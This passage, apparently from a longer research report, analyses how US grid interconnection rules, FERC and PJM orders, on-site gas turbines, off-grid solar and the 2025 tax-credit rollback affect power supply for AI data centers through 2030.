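Some of PJM's changes for shared sites took effect in April 2026. In June, FERC set terms for the three services but rejected part of PJM's filing and ordered more revisions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

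### Faster studies and non-firm service in the Great Plains

SPP moved sooner than the other grid operators. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes three SPP programs that FERC approved in the first half of 2026. One aims to give large loads a decision within 90 days. Another speeds up connections for power plants built to serve a nearby large load, if their output follows that load hour by hour. The third lets a data center use non-firm service for up to seven years while it waits for the upgrades that firm service requires.

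The non-firm service could save the most time. A 90-day decision would cut American Transmission Company's usual study time by three months to a little over a year, but construction that includes a line extension takes another 18 to 60 months. A data center that can start on non-firm service may avoid much of that wait, though it still needs a substation and enough local lines to reach the grid.

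### What FERC told the grid operators to do

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to PJM, MISO, SPP and the grid operators of California, New York and New England. Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose new ones, and could ask for up to 90 more days.

FERC's preliminary view was that PJM's rules were unreasonable because they didn't clearly explain how PJM or its transmission owners would study large loads promptly, within 60 to 90 days. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. A campus with several connections would count as a single site, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting it into 49 MW pieces. The separate PJM case covers sites that share a connection with a power plant.

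FERC asked PJM to consider accepting applications at any time, charging a nonrefundable fee and requiring more evidence of readiness at each stage. Applicants would also have to disclose similar requests for the same customer. These measures target the speculative applications that have inflated demand forecasts. FERC also wants studies to account for a data center's willingness to cut its power use, since it may then need fewer upgrades. It wants grid operators to offer such customers a suitable service.

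The orders protect existing and nearly complete agreements, so many campuses due in the next two years will probably connect under the old rules. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut off data centers first

PJM had been working on a tougher plan. From June 2027, a new data center of 50 MW or more would be among the first customers to lose power when supplies ran short, unless it brought enough new generating capacity to cover its demand. PJM would also stop buying capacity for data centers that didn't bring enough, starting with the auction for 2029–2030. Those data centers could connect before the region had enough power plants for everyone, but they would bear the risk of a shortage.

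FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, 2026. It objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*), a decision that belongs to the states. FERC also thought the plan appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It accepted only the 50 MW definition and a registry of large loads.

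The decision doesn't prevent PJM from offering non-firm service to customers who want it, and FERC's June order encourages PJM to do so. But a data center that can get firm service has little reason to volunteer unless non-firm service would connect it much sooner. PJM would probably need the states' help to make non-firm service compulsory.

Companies can still bring their own supply voluntarily. In October, Google agreed to buy 890 MW of additional output from upgrades at 11 nuclear reactors, with the first upgrade due by 2028. PJM also has a fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years. It expects to give them connection agreements in about ten months. However, it will accept at most ten applications a year, and the program expires at the end of 2027.

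### PJM's emergency power purchase

PJM also planned a one-time purchase of new generating capacity, after its July 2026 auction left it 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. It would offer longer contracts and pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, compared with the $325 cap in the ordinary auction. The region's governors wanted the cost charged to data centers that had neither brought new supply nor agreed to cut their use.

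PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30. The day before, FERC accepted the main design but suspended the purchase until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that PJM then postponed the purchase.

The planned purchase could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would be a 91% reduction without any new power plants. This is strong evidence that PJM's shortage depends heavily on its forecasts, though the lower ones could also prove wrong.

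### The November proposals

Five grid operators had proposed major changes by mid-November, according to Sonal Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026). PJM's plan is the most ambitious. PJM (2026) says it would study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. Developers would get early cost estimates, then have to show sooner that they were ready to build. PJM would also offer new services for flexible data centers, including temporary service while upgrades are built.

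Studying a power plant and a data center together could avoid unnecessary grid upgrades. If a 500 MW plant and a 500 MW data center connect close together, much of the plant's output may not need to cross the wider grid. Each might appear to need a new line if the two were studied separately.

But one year is at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC mentioned for large loads. Writing for an association of corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's plan would slow connections for both plants and customers. A joint study could also spread the generator queue's problem with withdrawals. If a large data center withdrew, engineers might have to recalculate the upgrades for the power plants they had studied with it. PJM hopes the stricter readiness requirements will reduce late withdrawals.

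| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| SPP's 90-day decisions | Approved January 2026 | Available now |
| SPP's non-firm service | Approved June 2026 | Available for up to seven years per customer |
| PJM's rules for shared sites | Partly in force since April 2026 | More revisions to come |
| PJM's 50 MW definition and registry | In force since October 12, 2026 | None |
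| PJM's emergency purchase | Suspended | February 28, 2027 |
| PJM's joint study | Waiting for FERC's decision | PJM wants a decision by mid-March 2027 |

If FERC approved the joint study in March 2027 and the first study began immediately, that study would finish around March 2028. A campus that needed a line extension would then get firm service between late 2029 and early 2033, based on American Transmission Company's construction times. The temporary service therefore matters much more than the faster study for data centers due in 2028.

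### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas can make rules that PJM can't, because the state regulates both retail service and the wholesale market on its main grid. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires customers with demand of 75 MW or more to pay for studies, show that they control their sites and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. FERC's order to PJM cites a related disclosure proposal by ERCOT.

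The law also requires large loads that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power during a grid emergency. ERCOT can tell some of them to run their backup generators or reduce their use before it has to disconnect customers. Texas thus requires the kind of flexibility that FERC stopped PJM from imposing.

But Senate Bill 6 mostly governs what happens in an emergency. It doesn't guarantee a data center an earlier connection in return for cutting its use outside emergencies, and it can't make up for a missing transmission line. It is also unclear how well the law deters speculative requests, since ERCOT was still assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large loads in April 2026, ten months after the governor signed the bill.

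### How much room flexible data centers could find

The best-known estimate of what flexible data centers could gain comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study. Norris and colleagues used nine years of hourly demand data from 22 regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region's demand. Whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's past seasonal peak, they cut the new load enough to stay below it. They calculated how much load each region could add before these cuts exceeded a chosen share of the new load's maximum annual use.

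| Limit on annual cuts | New load the grid could serve | Average hours a year with some cut | Equivalent hours of complete shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 88 |

A 1 GW site running constantly uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, and 0.25% of that is 21.9 GWh. The site could save this much by shutting down for 21.9 hours, running at half power for 43.8 hours, or cutting its use by a quarter for 87.6 hours. Over the 85 hours in the Duke estimate, the average cut would be about a quarter.

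Most cuts are partial because when demand exceeds the old peak, it is usually by only a little. Suppose a region's past peak is 100 GW and data centers add 5 GW. When everyone else uses 97 GW, the data centers need to cut 2 GW, or 40% of their draw. They have to stop using the grid completely only when everyone else's demand reaches 100 GW, and a typical summer has many more hours near that peak than at it.

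The 76 GW, which Epoch AI uses in its tally of supply, is a theoretical maximum. Norris and colleagues didn't model transmission limits, so a region could have enough power plants while the lines into its data center cluster were full. They also left out plant outages and assumed that new load would spread across all 22 regions, when most data centers are going to a few states. Growing demand from other customers would use some of the same spare capacity. And because the percentages are averages across several years, a severe winter could require many more hours of cuts.

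Technology companies have been reluctant to accept such cuts, although the lost computing would cost them little. Dylan Patel estimates annual revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt. Losing 0.25% of that would cost $75,000–100,000 a year, while connecting a year earlier would earn about 400 times as much. The companies may be more concerned about reliability. A company that sells computing may have promised its customers service on the hottest afternoon of the year, and it can't predict how long a cold spell will last.

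### Field trials and the November 2026 model

Small trials show that AI clusters can cut their power use to ease strain on the grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a test in Phoenix in which software from Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. The software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and kept the others within agreed performance limits. Google also signed agreements with two utilities in 2025 to reduce its power demand from machine learning when the grid is strained.

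The Phoenix cut is close to the average in the Duke analysis, where periods of cuts last 1.7 hours on average at the 0.25% limit. But it wouldn't have been enough in the worst hours, when the new load may have to leave the grid entirely. A data center would then have to run on batteries or generators, or stop working. The cluster also probably drew less than 1 MW, so the trial is weak evidence of how a gigawatt campus would perform.

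Large cuts in power use could destabilize the grid if data centers make them without warning. PJM has proposed separate rules to keep data centers connected during brief disturbances, so that many of them don't switch to backup power at once. A planned reduction is much safer, but the grid operator has to know when it will happen and how large it will be.

In *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (November 2026) modeled limits on transmission lines, one of the main omissions in the Duke study. They placed three data centers on a standard test network and simulated every hour of a year. The data centers could postpone batch work, such as processing large files, and send some user requests to other sites, but they had to finish all the work.

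If data centers couldn't postpone or move work, the test network could support 4,635 MW of them. Postponing work raised that by 21%, and moving it between sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW, because a company could move some work away from a crowded line and delay the rest. This suggests that flexibility can still help when lines are full, but the size of the gain depends on the network and on how much work can wait. The test network isn't a real grid, and the model schedules work with conditions in all 8,760 hours of the year known in advance, while an actual operator would have to rely on forecasts.

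The evidence suggests that new rules will speed up connections for data centers that can accept temporary or non-firm service, but most of the rules will come too late to provide much firm power by 2028. The clearest test will be how many megawatts connect through SPP's non-firm service by the end of 2027 and how often SPP has to cut that load.

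## Whether gas and other on-site power can replace a grid connection

A company that can't wait for the grid can generate electricity at the data center, usually from gas. OpenAI's Abilene campus and Meta's Hyperion data center both use gas, according to Epoch AI.

A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. A simple-cycle plant leaves out the steam stage, so it burns more gas for each kilowatt-hour but takes less time to build. AI companies often choose small simple-cycle turbines derived from jet engines. In a few EIA examples that Epoch AI cites, these cost over 50% more than combined-cycle turbines.

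Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Both come in small units, so a site can add them in steps. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they take far more land.

Two engineering papers estimate how long some of these options take. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of four ways to power an AI data center. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) presents a design for a site that starts on its own gas power and joins the grid later.

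| Option | Time to first power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 36–48 months | Epoch AI |
| Small simple-cycle turbines | 18–24 months | Epoch AI |
| Gas plant of either type | About 48 months | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Gas turbines or engines with batteries | About 24 months | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Solar with batteries | 24 months | Newkirk and colleagues |

The estimates for gas differ mainly because of the wait for turbines. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a turbine takes 36 months to arrive, the fastest time they found from a manufacturer, and that 12 of the 40 months of construction have to wait for it, for a total of four years. They also cite waiting lists of four to seven years. Epoch AI's shorter figure applies to small turbines and dates from December 2025. Manufacturers have sold much of their future output since then.

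### How many turbines US data centers could get

GE Vernova had contracts for 83 GW of gas turbines at the end of 2025 and 100 GW at the end of March 2026 (GE Vernova, *1Q 2026 Financial Results & Outlook*, 2026). By July the total was 116 GW, with 53 GW in orders and 63 GW in reservations for a place in the production schedule (GE Vernova, *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook*, 2026). The company now expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026).

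GE Vernova said in July that its turbine factories had reached an annual rate of 20 GW, although it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its output through 2030 and more than half of its 2031 output. A new customer for a large turbine will therefore probably wait until 2031, unless another buyer gives up an earlier delivery slot.

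Turbine prices have risen quickly. GE Vernova's orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more per kilowatt than those in the last quarter of 2025, and ServerNews reports that the company expects the average for 2026 to be almost 50% above 2025. Part of the second-quarter increase came from customers ordering more jet-derived turbines, which cost more per kilowatt.

Other large manufacturers are also expanding. Siemens Energy aims for more than 30 GW a year by 2028. In late 2025, Mitsubishi Heavy planned to double its output over two years, but Epoch AI found no figure in gigawatts. High prices may also be drawing in smaller manufacturers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews.

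A rough calculation suggests that 9 to 29 GW of new turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens could reach US data centers in time for 2030. It covers deliveries from 2027 to 2029, because many turbines delivered in 2030 would start running too late. If both companies meet their plans, and GE Vernova makes about 27 GW in 2029, they will produce 153 GW in those three years. US customers would get about 45 GW of that if they bought turbines in proportion to their share of each company's revenue. Data centers would get 9 GW of the US total if they took 20%, which is their share of GE Vernova's contracted capacity. They would get 29 GW if they took 65%, which was AI's share of Siemens's most recent orders in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

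US data centers would then receive 6 to 19% of the two companies' output. The low figure leaves out turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers over the grid, and neither figure includes Mitsubishi Heavy or smaller manufacturers. But the new data centers expected by 2030 will need 52 to 73 GW at peak, so even the high figure would cover only about half of that demand. Engines, fuel cells, solar or the grid would have to supply the rest.

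### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's Memphis data center opened mainly on gas turbines because the grid could supply so little. Epoch AI reports that xAI rented gas generation before it had a grid connection, installed turbines before it had permits, and even had a gas plant taken apart overseas and imported.

A large new source of air pollution normally needs a permit before construction begins. xAI maintained that its turbines were temporary and could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed and gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue. The following month, the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, approved 15 turbines, fewer than half the number opponents had counted at the site. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued new emission standards for gas turbines. The agency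 rejected the idea that portable turbines are exempt from permits but set looser emission limits for those in temporary use.

xAI also installed turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. By early November 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, faced a possible $6.1 million fine over the construction of its Mississippi data center and a new legal case over gas turbines, according to ServerNews. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter an AI company. At the rents Dylan Patel quotes, 100 MW of computing would bring in as much in about two days. A court order to shut down the turbines would cost far more.

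A company that follows the permitting rules may not lose much time. Regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application, so a company that applies when it orders small turbines could have its permit before they are ready to run. The greater risk is that regulators will doubt the plant can meet its limits, as regulators in New Mexico did with the turbines planned for Oracle's campus.

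### Getting enough gas to the site

An off-grid gas plant also needs a pipeline with enough spare capacity to supply it. According to Newkirk and colleagues, each extra dollar per million British thermal units (Btu) of gas raises the cost of power from a small plant by about 1.16 cents per kilowatt-hour. This implies that the plant burns about 11.6 million Btu for every megawatt-hour it delivers. At that rate, a 1 GW site running constantly on gas turbines would need about 270 million cubic feet of gas a day.

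A site beside a large pipeline may need only a short connection to get this much gas. Elsewhere, the developer has to wait for a new pipeline. FERC approves interstate gas pipelines, while states regulate pipelines within their borders and decide whether a pipeline may cross state land. Faster federal approval therefore wouldn't have been enough for Oracle's New Mexico campus, where the state refused to let a pipeline cross its land.

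The Memphis approach is hardest to copy at the largest sites because of the pipelines they would need. A developer can truck in turbines and place a few hundred megawatts of capacity along an existing pipeline, but a campus of several gigawatts would need a dedicated gas supply comparable to that of several large power stations.

### What a year's delay adds to the cost of power

Newkirk and colleagues calculated how much more a company should be willing to pay for power that arrives sooner. They modeled a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The four power options were a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of off-grid solar plant with batteries. Each off-grid system had to meet the site's full demand for at least 99% of the hours in a year.

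The two solar plants differ in whether they carry electricity as direct current (DC) or alternating current (AC). Panels and batteries produce DC, and computer chips run on it. The grid uses AC, so a conventional solar plant converts its output to AC, and the data center converts it back. An all-DC site skips these conversions, so it loses less power and needs no inverters, the devices that turn DC into AC. Newkirk and colleagues found that using DC throughout lowered the average cost by 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from the DC plant and 33 cents from the AC plant.

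Both are expensive compared with the grid, which costs 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Houston. If speed had no value, the grid would be cheapest in most places. The researchers therefore added the value of the computing that a company gives up while it waits for power:

Speed-adjusted cost = (construction costs + operating costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount both the costs and the electricity by 7% a year, so later years count for less. They value lost computing at $2.40 for each hour a chip sits idle, which is the hourly price of renting an H100. At that rate, a year of waiting costs the modeled site $2.1 billion.

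Each year of waiting for power adds roughly 20 cents per kilowatt-hour when the loss is spread over the life of the power plant. (Newkirk and colleagues value a saving of 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at $570 million, which implies 9.2 billion kilowatt-hours of discounted output. A loss of $2.1 billion in the third year is worth $1.8 billion today, or 19 cents per kilowatt-hour.) Solar power that costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour more than grid power is therefore about as attractive if the solar plant opens one year earlier, and far more attractive if it opens three years earlier.

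| Cheapest option after adjusting for speed | Gas takes four years | Gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| DC solar with batteries | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Gas | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 15% | 9% |

The grid is the better option in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years. It is also the better option in Maine, where sunlight is poor and grid connections are the fastest in the country.

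### Assumptions behind the 85%

The result depends most on how long the gas plant takes to come online. Cutting one year from its schedule makes gas the better choice in a third of the country. Epoch AI and Ghosh and colleagues think gas can be ready in two years, but Newkirk and colleagues didn't report that case. Solar would then have no speed advantage, and gas would be cheaper for large sites in most locations. In eastern Colorado, gas matches DC solar on cost at about 30 MW and is cheaper at larger sizes. The study also leaves out engines and fuel cells, which developers use partly because turbines are scarce.

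The two-year schedule for solar may be optimistic. It comes from an earlier study by Baranko and colleagues, though Newkirk and colleagues also checked it with industry experts. Epoch AI quotes an off-grid solar report that puts land and permits at one to two years and construction at another one to two, for a total of two to four years. If solar took three years, it would lose about half its lead over gas and much of its lead over the grid.

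The $2.40 value placed on an hour of lost computing is probably too high for companies that can plan around a delay, because it is the full rental price, which covers the chip as well as profit. A company whose chips are already in a warehouse loses that full amount, but one that knows its power will be late can order the chips later, as Amazon often does, and lose only the profit. If a company loses less than $1.61 for each hour of delay, waiting for the grid is a better choice than solar in about half of the country. Newkirk and colleagues reply that a company training its own leading models may value an hour at well above the rental price.

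Other assumptions favor the grid. The study assumes grid customers pay the ordinary industrial rate and leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which could be high. It also estimates how long these customers wait for a connection from the queue of power plants waiting to connect, because comparable data on large loads don't exist.

The 85% is a share of locations on a map, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as a site in Northern Virginia. The share of planned data centers for which solar would be cheapest could be much lower.

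### Why large sites rarely run on solar

As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar, which suggests that off-grid solar isn't the best option in most of the country. Epoch also cited an estimate that off-grid solar in the Southwest alone could supply over 1,000 GW of data centers, so a lack of sunlight isn't the obstacle.

Land is a more likely obstacle. If solar panels produce a quarter of their capacity on average, a 1 GW data center needs at least 4 GW of them to generate enough energy over a year. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, those panels would cover about 26 square miles, more than Manhattan. The price of the land hardly affects the cost of power. But a developer may need a long time to acquire that much land and get approval to build on it, and their study includes no such delay.

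The site needs still more panels and batteries to get through bad weather. Two locations with nearly the same annual sunlight can have very different costs, because each plant must be sized for its cloudiest week. Power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California.

The all-DC design also adds risk because some of its safety equipment isn't yet on the market, common design standards are missing, and most electricians and engineers have trained on AC systems. Nobody has shown how a complete system performs at more than 100 MW. A developer in a hurry could build an AC solar plant with proven equipment but would lose the 18% cost advantage.

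### Reliability, fuel prices and emissions

A system that meets demand 99% of the time falls short for almost 88 hours a year. For training, Newkirk and colleagues find that going from 90% to 99% yields extra computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which justifies the cost in every climate they tested except Seattle's. Going to 99.9% doesn't justify the cost in any of those climates. Meeting demand 99% of the time is acceptable for a training run that can pause, but a company that has promised its customers constant service needs more.

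A gas plant can run through a cloudy week, but its turbines still break down and need maintenance. The modeled gas site therefore includes enough backup diesel generators to run the whole facility, so the company pays for its power capacity twice. AI training also causes sudden swings in demand, which a large grid absorbs more easily than a few turbines can. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, gas generation and batteries powered a data center reliably, but a simulation can't show how often the equipment would fail in practice.

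Fuel prices matter less than delay. The difference in gas prices between Oklahoma and California changes the cost of power by 8 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half as much as a year's delay does. Within a state, Newkirk and colleagues estimate that normal price swings typically change the cost of power by about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A company worried about prices can build a combined-cycle plant, which burns less gas, but may have to wait longer for it.

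Emissions are a stronger objection to using small turbines for years. A 1 GW site running constantly on turbines that burn 11.6 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour would emit roughly 5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A company that expects to use them only temporarily has little reason to pay more for efficient ones, so a delayed grid connection could mean years of more pollution than planned.

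### Whether off-grid sites later join the queue

Many owners who open a site without a grid connection will still want one later. Ghosh and colleagues propose a schedule on which a campus opens after about 24 months with gas generation and batteries. It has the transformer and high-voltage equipment for a grid connection by month 36, and the connection arrives between months 48 and 60. The owner then keeps some of the turbines as backup and uses the freed electrical equipment to supply more buildings.

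On this schedule, a data center with on-site power stays in the queue for a grid connection. It needs the same studies and lines as any other site, and the grid still needs enough firm power to supply it if the company wants firm service. The company gains two to three years of computing while it waits. Because it keeps its generators, it could also accept non-firm service and connect before all the upgrades are finished.

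If many companies do this, on-site power could hide part of the shortage until the end of the decade. Companies that opened several gigawatts of data centers on gas in 2028 might seek grid power for them in 2030 or 2031, just as other customers' demand was growing. The delay would give grid operators more time to prepare, but only if they included those sites in their forecasts from the start.

The evidence suggests that on-site power can keep delays short for companies that already have turbines or can use small ones. Companies starting now that need large turbines before 2030 are likely to face a shortage, judging by manufacturers' order books. The clearest test will be how many gigawatts of data centers open on their own power in 2027 and 2028, and whether any developer can build a large off-grid solar site in two years.

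## What the 2025 tax-credit rollback does to new solar, wind and storage

Most large gas turbines are already sold through 2030, so solar farms, wind farms and batteries make up most of what US developers can add to the grid before then. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a July 2025 budget law, ended the federal tax credits for new wind and solar years earlier than planned but kept them for batteries. Federal agencies also delayed permits for wind and solar projects.

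### What the credits paid and what changed

The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act gave the owner of a new low-carbon power plant a choice of two tax credits. The investment credit cut the owner's taxes by 30% of the construction cost. The production credit paid about 3 cents for each kilowatt-hour the plant generated in its first ten years. To get these rates, builders had to meet wage and apprenticeship rules, and projects could earn more by using American equipment. Batteries generate nothing, so they could get only the investment credit.

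| Technology | Full credit under the 2022 law | Full credit under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | Start construction by the end of 2033, or later if power plant emissions stayed high | Start by July 4, 2026, or open by the end of 2027 |
| Batteries, nuclear and geothermal | Same | Start by the end of 2033 |

For batteries, nuclear and geothermal, the credit falls to three-quarters of its full value for projects that start in 2034 and half for those that start in 2035, then ends. The 2025 law also gave fuel cells a 30% credit even if they run on gas, which helps data centers that use them for on-site power.

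In August 2025, the Treasury Department made it harder for wind and solar developers to prove that they had started construction. Developers could previously qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, often on equipment that sat in a warehouse. Treasury withdrew that option for all but small solar projects. Developers now have to do significant physical work, such as digging foundations or having a manufacturer build a transformer to order.

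A project that passes this test has to open by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year work started, or the developer has to prove that work never stopped. The deadline is the end of 2029 for projects started in 2025 and the end of 2030 for those started in the first half of 2026. This protects many projects through 2030, but only if they can connect to the grid in time. A developer who requested a connection in June 2026 and waited the recent median of 58 months would open in April 2031.

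The law also denies credits to projects that rely too heavily on companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a battery project starts in 2026, at least 55% of the cost of its manufactured equipment must come from other suppliers. A project that spends $50 million of its $100 million equipment budget on Chinese battery cells would reach only 50% and lose the whole credit. The minimum rises to 75% for battery projects that start after 2029. Solar projects that start in 2026 need only 40%, and projects that started before 2026 are exempt from the test. The rule could hurt batteries most, because China makes most of the world's cells.

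### One solar farm with and without the credit

Suppose a developer builds a 100 MW solar farm for $150 million, and its average output is a quarter of its capacity. It generates 219,000 megawatt-hours a year. Investors who want a 7% return over 25 years need $12.9 million a year, and running the farm costs another $2 million. The electricity therefore costs about $68 per megawatt-hour.

A 30% credit is worth $45 million. It leaves investors only $105 million to recover, which lowers the cost of the electricity to about $50 per megawatt-hour. The production credit would be worth almost the same, at $6.6 million a year for ten years, or a present value of $46 million. Losing either one raises the cost of the electricity by about 35%, or $18 per megawatt-hour. The increase would be larger at a cloudier site or with higher interest rates.

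An AI company can easily afford this. A 1 GW campus that bought all its electricity from such farms would pay about $155 million more a year. Dylan Patel estimates annual revenue of $30–40 million per megawatt, so the extra cost would be at most about half a percent of the campus's revenue.

Other buyers are more sensitive to price than AI companies. Utilities have to justify their costs to state regulators, and a solar farm in Texas that sells at market prices earns little at midday. Developers will probably cancel more projects that depend on utilities or market prices than projects with a contract from an AI company. Those cancellations would still affect AI, because data centers on the grid draw on the same supply as everyone else.

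### The slowdown in federal permits

In July 2025, an Interior Department memo added three levels of review for wind and solar decisions, the last by the Interior secretary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting*. The memo covered at least 68 kinds of permitting action, ESG Dive reports. Many solar farms on private land need no Interior permit, so the reviews mattered most for projects on federal land or in federal waters.

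On April 21, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the reviews and four other restrictions by Interior and the Army Corps of Engineers. Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, which filed a brief supporting the developers, summarizes the ruling in *Federal Court Enjoins DOI’s Anti-Renewable Actions in Renew Northeast v. DOI* (2026). The judge cited a report estimating that the delays put $8.4 billion to $25.6 billion in tax credits at risk. At $45 million per 100 MW, that would cover 19 to 57 GW of solar farms like the one above. The actual capacity at risk was probably smaller, because wind farms usually earn more credit per megawatt.

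The ruling is preliminary, and Holland & Hart's *Federal court halts wind and solar permitting freeze* advises developers to document that they belong to one of the groups that sued. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the administration would appeal, according to Siegel's *Wright meets with Republicans on permitting* (2026).

In June, in a separate case, the Interior Department dropped its appeal of a court ruling against its pause on new wind approvals (Farah and Clark, 2026, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*).

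The Defense Department has also delayed onshore wind farms. It has to check whether new turbines would interfere with military operations, and industry groups told Siegel that it was holding up more than a hundred projects. On August 6, a federal judge in Oregon suspended the freeze on these reviews nationwide (Tamborrino, 2026, *Judge orders Pentagon to restart stalled wind project reviews*). But the deadline for starting construction had passed a month earlier, and a wind farm that missed it can get the credit only if it opens by the end of 2027. That is unlikely for a large project that still needs federal clearance.

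In December 2025, the administration halted five nearly complete offshore wind farms. One was Dominion Energy's 2.6 GW project off Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Judges ruled against the orders, and three of the projects had resumed work by late January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate has three months to pass permitting reform, GOP negotiator warns*. Some judges suggested the government wasn't making its national-security argument in good faith, Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports. The court rulings haven't ended the uncertainty, though. In October 2026, the administration sought to reconsider its approval of a wind project off Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*.

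Developers have mostly won these cases, but they can't recover the months they lost. Investors may also charge more to finance a project if they think the government could stop it halfway through construction.

### What developers are building now

So far, neither the tax law nor the permit delays has caused a national drop in construction. The United States added 27.2 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries in 2025. In the 12 months to September 2026, it added 27.6 GW of solar, 18.2 GW of batteries and 10 GW of wind, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA: US Battery Fleet Hits 55.7 GW* (2026), which uses federal data.

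The table estimates how much of that new capacity planners could count on at peak demand. It uses PJM's ratings for solar and wind and Epoch AI's figure of 80% for gas. The 59% for batteries is PJM's rating for a four-hour battery, as quoted by a reader of the economics newsletter Apricitas. The 2027 solar and wind forecasts come from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The battery forecast, also from EIA, appears in Walton (2026), *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*.

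| Source | Added in the year to September 2026 | Share counted at the peak | Firm supply added | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 18.2 GW | 59% | 10.7 GW | More than 26 GW |
| Gas | 5.8 GW | 80% | 4.6 GW | 1.7 GW in the year to September, after retirements |
| Solar | 27.6 GW | 13% | 3.6 GW | 40 GW |
| Wind | 10.0 GW | 34% | 3.4 GW | 10 GW |

The total is about 22 GW of firm supply, or 20 GW after coal plant retirements. That is roughly what AI alone would need each year to reach 100 GW by 2030. Batteries supplied almost half of the total, more than twice as much as gas.

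This estimate probably overstates how much batteries help. Each new battery adds less than the last, because during a long cold spell they all run out at about the same time. Batteries are also in the wrong places for much of the data center industry. Texas and California have about 64% of US battery capacity, while PJM has the most visible shortage.

Solar developers usually finish less than they plan. In February, they expected to add 43.4 GW in 2026, but EIA's November outlook implies about 31 GW, or 71% of the plan. Some of the delayed solar farms will open in 2027, which is one reason EIA expects a record that year. *EIA: 83 GW of renewables and storage coming in 12 months* (Lewis, 2026) reports plans for another 82.7 GW of renewables and storage by about mid-2027. If developers again finish 71% of what they plan, they will add about 59 GW, slightly more than in the past year.

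The tax law probably explains part of this growth. A developer who missed the July 2026 deadline can still get the credit by opening before the end of 2027, so some farms that would have opened in 2028 will open early. EIA's counts of new capacity can't show how large this effect is, because they record when a plant opens, not when it started construction for tax purposes.

### How much capacity the models expect the country to lose

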